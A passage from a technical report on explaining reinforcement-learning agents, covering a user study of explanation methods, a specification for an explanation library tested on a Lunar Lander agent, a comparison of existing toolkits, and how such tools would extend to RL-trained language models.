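("Confidently" combines the answers "confident" and "very confident", and the last column is participants' own rating.)

With 400 answers, guessing would usually score between about 21% and 29%, so the results for SARFA and the action description are consistent with guessing. The temporal reward summary did better overall mainly because of one goal. Only the agent that learned to die expected negative rewards, and participants identified it 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. Only the videos beat guessing for every goal, with scores ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for pills and ghosts.

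SARFA's maps seem to have misled people, because the most popular answer for each of the four goals was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the same parts of the screen would matter to the network as to a person.

Confidence was an unreliable guide to accuracy. With the videos, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, but with the action description it fell from 29% to 21%. Ratings were also unreliable, since participants felt they understood the action description almost as well as the videos but were right about half as often with it.

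An important gap in the study is that no group simply watched the agent play. The winning method was a video of the agent playing, so it may have won only because several seconds of behaviour reveal more about a goal than a single action does. Towers also helped develop the methods that came first and second. Some participants said the instructions confused them, which may have lowered the scores for the more technical explanations.

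### Why different tests have different winners

The action description shows most clearly how the choice of test affects the result. It would be almost unbeatable in a test where people predict the agent's next action, because it states that action. Participants also thought they understood it, but it was nearly useless for identifying the agent's goal, because agents with different goals often make the same move.

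SARFA did badly on goals but had the best results in the chess experiment by Puri and colleagues, where people needed to know which pieces mattered for one good move. RACCER's counterfactuals also helped people with one task but not another.

Satisfaction depends partly on how much effort an explanation takes to read. PolicyExplainer's short drawings would probably have scored higher on satisfaction than the long text even if some of them had been wrong. Familiar, fluent reasons are also pleasant to read, so satisfaction ratings favour explanations that confirm what the reader already believes.

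Finding a fault, by contrast, requires information that conflicts with the reader's expectations. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to rely on a few hint pixels. Someone could correctly predict every move these agents made and still not notice that they relied on the pixels. A saliency map that showed this reliance would be valuable even if it were ugly, slow to read and no help in predicting the next move.

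### What a researcher can take from studies of lay users

The methods could rank differently for the lander's owner than for Towers and colleagues' Prolific participants. The participants spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey and could not run the agent, while the owner can replay a descent, change a state and spend a week on one crash. Participants also had to work out what a chart of future rewards meant, but the owner already knows every term in the reward. The temporal reward summary could therefore be much more useful to the owner than its 34.9% suggests.

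The owner usually also chose the agent's reward, so identifying the agent's goal is seldom difficult. It becomes difficult when the agent has learned something other than what the owner intended, as the Lunar Lander agents did when they followed the shaping rewards.

The warning about overconfidence probably applies to experts too. Nobody has shown that they are immune, and the studies of DQNViz and DRLViz did not measure whether experts' conclusions were right. The owner can guard against overconfidence by counting how many predictions based on an explanation come true in new descents.

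To find out which tools help with debugging, a research group could plant a fault in an agent and see who finds it. For example, it could train a second lander whose horizontal-velocity reading is random noise, then show everyone the same replays but give explanations to only half the participants. If explanations raised the share of people who found the fault from 50% to 80%, the study would need about 39 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few laboratories have that many colleagues available, but giving each person several agents with different faults would reduce the number needed.

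## What a comprehensive library would have to contain

The lander's owner currently has to connect the agent to several packages to answer all five questions, and each package has its own way of loading a network and storing descents. Most of these packages don't check their explanations against the policy. A comprehensive library would connect to the agent once, offer at least one method for each question, and test each explanation before showing it.

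### The parts and how to check them

The table turns these needs into a specification. Each part includes a check so developers can tell whether the software meets the requirement.

| Part | What it has to do | How a developer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent adapter | Apply the agent's own preprocessing, name the inputs, and report whether it offers policy queries, V, Q, gradients and activations | Logged observations reproduce the logged actions, and the average return matches training |
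| Environment adapter | Report whether it can replay a run, restore a saved state or build a hypothetical one | Restoring a state twice and repeating the same actions gives the same result |
| Rollout format | Store every step in labelled fields, with the settings needed to repeat the run | A separate program can replay a descent from the file |
| Methods | Answer each of the five questions in at least one way | Each method finds a known answer in a test agent |
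| Explanation object | Keep the answer together with the settings that produced it | Rerunning with the stored settings gives the same answer |
| Fidelity and stability tests | Run with every explanation | A random ranking of the inputs fails |
| Displays | Show the answer, the test results and a replay of the moment | Users notice when a test has failed |
| Documentation and upkeep | Provide a working example for each question | The examples run on current versions of Gymnasium and PyTorch |

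An adapter is a wrapper that also reports what access it provides. It should report each kind of access separately, because an agent may supply state values (V) but not action values (Q), and a simulator may replay past states but not build hypothetical ones. The library should verify these reports as soon as the user connects the agent, since it can still produce an explanation despite many connection errors. If a check fails or the library receives no trained model, it should stop instead of training a new model the way EARL does.

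The common rollout format should mark each field as an observation, an output of the agent or bookkeeping such as the seed, because a method can easily be given one kind of data in place of another. Xiong and colleagues store XRL-Bench's data as CSV files or as an MDPDataset, a format from the reinforcement-learning library d3rlpy. Their example code removes the "action" and "reward" columns and treats everything left as the state. Suppose the lander's owner passed in a log that also contained the action probabilities. TabularSHAP's trees would learn to predict the action from those probabilities, and the chart would attribute the action mostly to the policy's own output and very little to the falling speed. Nothing would trigger an error.

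Results need a fixed structure too. Afful (2025), in *ExplainBench*, presents a benchmark for supervised models that wraps SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a method for finding counterfactuals. Every wrapper has an `explain` function that takes one input and returns a Python dictionary, so a program can switch methods without other changes. But a dictionary can hold anything, and two similar charts may rest on different baselines. A library for agents should return an object that always contains:

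- the state and the output that the method explained, such as the main engine's logit minus the right engine's;
- the method, its version, its settings and the random seed;
- the baseline states themselves, not just a description of them;
- a fingerprint of the policy, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files;
- the answer and its test results.

The fingerprint has to cover the separately saved normalisation statistics as well as the weights.

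### One tested method for each question

| Question | Core method | Access it needs | Test that comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Shapley values for the gap between two actions | Policy queries and recorded states | Change the top-ranked input and a random one, then compare the effects |
| Why not another action? | Simulate holding each action for a few frames | Policy queries and state restoration | Repeat with many seeds and report the uncertainty |
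| Where does the agent fail? | Search the log for low returns and for large errors in V | Logs, and V if available | Look for the same failure in new descents |
| What rule does it follow? | A decision tree that imitates the policy | Logs and policy queries | Measure agreement for each action on unseen descents |
| What does the network compute? | A linear probe, followed by changes to the activations | Activations and the rest of the network | Compare with a probe on the raw inputs and with random changes |

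Unlike reward decomposition, these methods all work on an already trained agent, and they avoid the long training that GANterfactual-RL needs for each policy. RACCER would be a good early addition because it uses the same restored states as the simulation of held actions.

Developers can test each method on agents whose correct explanation they already know. For feature scores, they could give a lander a ninth input that contains the correct action and train it to rely on that input, much as Greydanus and colleagues did with hint pixels. Any attribution method in the library should rank the ninth input first. For the decision tree, they could write a policy with three simple rules and see whether the tree recovers them. For the failure search, they could use a lander that cuts its engines whenever it drifts too far right. A method that fails these tests shouldn't be in the library, though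 passing them doesn't guarantee a correct answer for an ordinary agent.

Testing feature scores adds little computation. Exact Shapley values for 200 lander decisions take about 5.1 million policy evaluations, or 25,600 per decision. Replacing the top-ranked input and one other with 100 recorded values each, in all 200 states, takes another 40,000 evaluations, less than 1% of the total. Flying altered descents takes much longer, so a library could reasonably run that test only when the user asks for it, as long as the display shows when it hasn't been run.

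### The minimum core and its extensions

A minimum core could support a single memoryless agent that chooses from a short list of actions and has a working simulator. That covers DQN and PPO lander agents. Other agents need more than an extra adapter, because some of the questions about them are different.

**Continuous control** has no fixed list of alternative actions, so a user who asks "why not another action?" has to specify one, such as 20% less thrust. Some measures also change. Sequeira and Gervasio use a different formula for IxDRL's confidence when actions follow a bell-shaped distribution, so the same value need not mean the same level of confidence under both formulas, even though the measure has the same name.

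A **recurrent agent** bases its choice partly on memory, so a restored state has to include that memory. Scoring only the current inputs would leave out anything the agent saw earlier. Scoring the inputs from 50 steps would raise the lander's total from eight to 400, far too many to try every subset.

In a multi-agent task, if one agent had acted differently, the outcome would depend on how the other agents responded, so the user has to choose whether those agents react or repeat their recorded moves. The policy graphs that Tormos and colleagues built for Overcooked-AI summarise past behaviour and don't simulate alternative actions.

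**Offline agents** learn from existing records, often because experimenting would be unsafe, as with medical treatment. Without a simulator, the library can still provide feature scores and a decision tree, but it can't check what would have happened after another action. It could estimate the result from similar records, but there will be few such records where people rarely chose that action.

Developers can postpone these methods, but they should include the necessary fields in the rollout format from the start. An empty field for memory or for an agent's identity adds almost no overhead. Without such a field, people who record recurrent agents now will have to record them again later.

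### An example session with the lander

The pseudocode below shows how a session might look, with invented results. The owner connects a PPO agent, selects a moment from a recorded descent and asks which inputs led the agent to prefer the main engine over the right engine.

```
agent = connect_agent("lander_ppo.zip", statistics = "lander_norm.pkl")
env   = connect_environment("LunarLander-v3")
lib   = Library(agent, env)

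lib.check_connection()
    average return over 50 descents    243   (end of training: 240)
    logged actions reproduced          100%
    same state restored twice          same result

log   = lib.record(runs = 1000, first_seed = 10000)
state = log.run(731).step(212)

lib.methods(question = "which inputs mattered", state = state)
    shapley_gap             available
    integrated_gradients    available
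    sarfa                   unavailable: this agent has no Q-values

result = lib.explain(
    method     = "shapley_gap",
    state      = state,
    action     = "main engine",
    instead_of = "right engine",
    baseline   = log.sample(100, where = "in the air", seed = 7))

result.show()
    average gap in baseline states    -0.35
    vertical velocity                 +1.10
    height                            +0.55
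    angle                             -0.30
    horizontal velocity               +0.20
    horizontal position               +0.10
    angular velocity                  -0.05
    leg contacts                       0.00
    gap in this state                 +1.25

    fidelity, 200 states              top input    random other input
    change using recorded values        0.98             0.31
    change using small noise            0.11             0.10
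    status: supported by one test, inconclusive in the other
```

The policy gives the main engine a probability of 70% and the right engine 20%, so the gap between their logits is

$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.20} = 1.25$$

In the baseline states the gap averages −0.35, a slight preference for the right engine. The scores account for the difference of 1.60. The angle's score is negative because the tilt favoured the right engine, but the falling speed and height outweighed it. The leg contacts score exactly zero because every baseline state is in the air.

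The fidelity check covers 200 similar states, each from a different descent. Replacing the top-ranked input with recorded values changes the gap about three times as much as replacing another input. Adding small noise to either input barely changes the gap, so that test neither supports nor contradicts the ranking. The owner could then fly altered descents to see whether a gentler fall makes the agent switch engines.

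Someone who could query the policy but had no simulator would get the same feature scores. If they asked what would have happened with the right engine, the library should report that it can't answer the question. It should not substitute a different measure under the same name without telling the user, as IxDRL does with riskiness.

### What the existing toolkits cover

The table compares seven packages against the five questions. "Partly" means that a package provides related information but not a direct answer. IxDRL, for example, uses SHAP to explain its own measures, such as confidence, rather than the agent's choice of action.

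| Toolkit | Inputs | Another action | Weak points | Rule | Internals | Agents | Tests of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARLIN | – | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | PPO; others with custom code | – |
| IxDRL | Partly | – | Yes | – | – | Four families | – |
| EARL | – | Yes | – | – | – | Any with a wrapper | Success rate, similarity, plausibility, diversity |
| XRL-Bench | Yes | – | – | – | – | Supplied agents or the user's own | Fidelity and stability |
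| SafeRL-Lite | Yes | – | – | – | – | DQN | – |
| pgeon | – | Partly | – | Yes | – | Any with recorded runs | – |
| explainable-rl | Yes | – | – | – | – | Its own learners | – |

None of the seven fully answers more than one question, and none fully covers the network's internal computation. TalkToAgent answers more of the questions, but it doesn't explain the whole policy.

Several of the packages have parts that a larger library could copy. In EARL, Gajcin and colleagues keep the evaluation code separate from the explanation methods, and users can add their own metrics. EARL can also log the agent's actions, the explanations and the environment's responses during a simulation. In ARLIN, Tapley and colleagues separate calculation from plotting, so the existing plotting functions can display a new analysis that returns its results in a standard `GraphData` object. SafeRL-Lite exports its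 scores as CSV or JSON files, which many other programs can read.

The module list in *explainable-RL* includes software tests for the package's agents, data handling, environments, SHAP values and partial-dependence plots, but not for its two evaluation modules. Software tests only check that the code does what its developers intended. SHAP code can pass them all and still give the lander's owner a misleading ranking because of a poor baseline.

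### Whether anyone maintains the software

The owner also needs software that works with current versions of Python and Gymnasium. The table gives the date of each project's most recent recorded activity. For EARL, XRL-Bench and SafeRL-Lite, this is the year of the paper, which doesn't show whether anyone has updated the code since. The other records are old enough that a project may have changed, so a user should check the repository before choosing.

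| Project | Latest dated activity | Date of the record | Licence, tests and versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARLIN | Code change, 6 February 2024 | 1 April 2025 | Apache 2.0; unit tests; Ubuntu 18.04 and Python 3.11.6 |
| IxDRL | Code change, 2024 or 2025 | 2025 | Supports RLlib |
| EARL | Paper, 2026 | – | Default agents use Stable-Baselines3 |
| XRL-Bench | Paper, 2024 | – | Supplies trained agents and data |
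| SafeRL-Lite | Paper, 2025 | – | Installs with pip |
| pgeon | Release, about February 2024 | May 2024 | Licence listed as "Other"; works with Gymnasium |
| explainable-rl | Undated documentation | – | Software tests for most modules |
| rlpe | Release 0.0.1, 11 September 2021 | – | Accompanies one paper |

MITRE's *ARLIN* (2023) has the most detailed record. Its repository page gives a creation date of 8 November 2023, and the last change came 90 days later, so by April 2025 the code had not changed for almost 14 months. The installation instructions also send users to MITRE's GitLab server instead of the public GitHub address, so outsiders may have trouble installing it.

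MITRE prepared the project for other contributors. Its online manual, *ARLIN*, has tutorials, a code reference and instructions for running the tests. Tapley and colleagues hoped the library would grow "through continued author maintenance and community development". Their funding came from a 2023 programme for early-career researchers, and its end may explain why the changes stopped, but the repository record contains no stated reason.

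Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has less detail on the other projects. Its *explainable-rl* page shows that InterestingnessXRL, the predecessor of IxDRL, had gone almost five years without a change. Its *pgeon-xai* entry lists 24 downloads of pgeon in one month of 2024, but is too old to show whether pgeon is still active. Pgeon's interface has changed between versions, and so has the name that a program imports, from `pgeon_xai` in version 1.0 (PyPI's *pgeon-xai*) to `pgeon` in version 1.0.1 (*pgeon*).

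The rlpe package is an example of code written for one paper. According to piwheels' *rlpe* (2021), it supplements *Reinforcement Learning Explainability via Model Transforms* and has had a single release, in September 2021. Its developers made the code easier to use by publishing it as an installable package, and they didn't promise a general toolkit. But the release came three years before Gymnasium 1.0, so anyone who wanted to use it on a current lander environment would probably have to adapt it first.

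Training libraries show that reinforcement-learning software can attract continuing work. Ecosyste.ms' *XuanCe* records a change to XuanCe, a broad training library, on 26 May 2026, the day before the index copied the page. XuanCe had 1,065 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks), compared with 11 for ARLIN in 2025. It also had 31 open issues, while ARLIN had none, perhaps because few people were using ARLIN rather than because it had no bugs.

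An explanation library would need maintenance for as long as people used it, even if nobody added a method, because the libraries it depends on change, including popular ones. Stable-Baselines3 replaced Stable Baselines and moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch, so tools that read the old networks needed new code. Gymnasium 1.0 then changed when parallel environments reset, which affected programs that record episodes. A library meant to last therefore needs a maintainer whose job continues after the first paper.

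### One library or several packages

With a single library, users connect their agent only once, and developers can apply the same tests to every method. But all the methods must work with the same versions of Python, Gymnasium and PyTorch. ARLIN's developers tried it on one version of Python, and pgeon's demonstration needs RLlib, so merging even these two could take considerable work. If an update breaks one method, the developers must repair or remove it before they can release the rest.

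Small packages avoid this because each team maintains its own method, and with a shared file format the owner would need to record the lander's descents only once. But some questions can't be answered from a file alone. To find out what would happen if the lander fired its right engine for twenty frames, a package has to query the policy and restore the simulator. The teams would have to agree on how to do both, which would mean designing most of the library's core.

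The best compromise is probably a small core that contains the adapters, the rollout format, the explanation object and the tests, with the methods in separate packages. Stable-Baselines3 has a similar division, with additional algorithms in SB3-Contrib. The main obstacle is persuading other teams to use the core, since they already have their own formats. The core's developers could start by writing converters for ARLIN's data sets and XRL-Bench's CSV files, which would make the core useful before other teams changed their code.

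### Many methods or a few well-tested ones

Different explanation methods can give different results for the same model and input, as Afful notes. A library with several methods for each question lets users see these disagreements, which they would miss if they ran only one method. Even LIME's own results can vary between runs, because it relies on random changes to the input.

But more methods also give users more chances to find the answer they expected. Suppose seven methods ranked the lander's eight inputs completely at random. The probability that at least one of them put the falling speed first would be

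$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^7 \approx 61\%$$

Real methods are not random or independent, so this figure only illustrates the problem. An owner who already suspected the falling speed could still pick the one chart that supported this suspicion and ignore the other six.

Each method also adds maintenance work. A sensible default would be one well-tested method per question, with others available as extensions. When a user wants a comparison, the library could run all the suitable methods and report how far they agree, so that users don't choose a method after seeing its result.

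### Whether easy access spreads misleading explanations

Afful's benchmark includes a web application for people with little programming experience. Afful considers wider access a benefit, but there are good reasons to worry about it. In the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, people were often confident about wrong answers, and Xiong and colleagues caution that relying too much on human judgements can reward explanations for being persuasive.

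Better software could increase the number of wrong explanations even if it made each one more reliable. Suppose researchers using their own code produce 100 explanations, of which 40 are wrong. A library with built-in tests might reduce the error rate to 10% but make explanations so easy to produce that people generate 1,000, of which 100 would be wrong.

Keeping the methods hard to use is not much of a safeguard, however. Atrey and colleagues collected saliency-map claims from published papers and found that almost none had further experimental support. The researchers who made those claims were skilled enough to run the code without a general toolkit. They lacked tests of their claims, and a library could run some of those tests automatically.

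Users can easily ignore a warning in a log file, so when a chart fails its fidelity test, the library should show the failure in the chart's title and keep it there when the user exports the image for a paper. To test whether this works, researchers could give two groups the same explanations, some deliberately wrong, and show the test results to only one group. If both groups accepted the wrong explanations equally often, the warning would need a different design.

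### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The state is then the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a rollout is a complete response with its reward. The explanation object and the rollout format would need few changes to support language models, and the library would still have to record the exact model and random seed.

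If the model only writes text, restoring a state is easier than in the lander's simulator. The library can submit the first half of a response, replace the next sentence and let the model continue. Repeating this 50 times would show how the change affects the average reward. If the model also sends emails or edits files, the library has to restore the mailboxes and files too, which is harder than restoring the lander's physics engine.

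Feature scores are harder to produce for language models. The lander's eight named inputs have 256 subsets, but the sentences in a 20-sentence prompt have more than a million. Removing some sentences may also leave a text that makes no sense, just as setting one of the lander's readings to zero may produce a state that makes no sense. Explaining a single token is rarely useful, because a decision such as which method to use for a maths problem may extend over several paragraphs, so someone has to choose which stretch of text counts as the decision. There is no obvious equivalent of a small decision tree, because a prompt doesn't provide a short list of readings for the tree to test.

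Probes and changes to activations work much the same way on a language model if the user has the weights. Customers who reach a model only through a company's website would be limited to methods that work by querying it.

Some language models write out their reasoning before answering. They generate this text in the same way as the rest of the response, so it may not reflect how they reached the answer. A library should let users test it by altering one step of the reasoning and having the model continue from there. If the answer almost never changes, that step probably had little influence on it.
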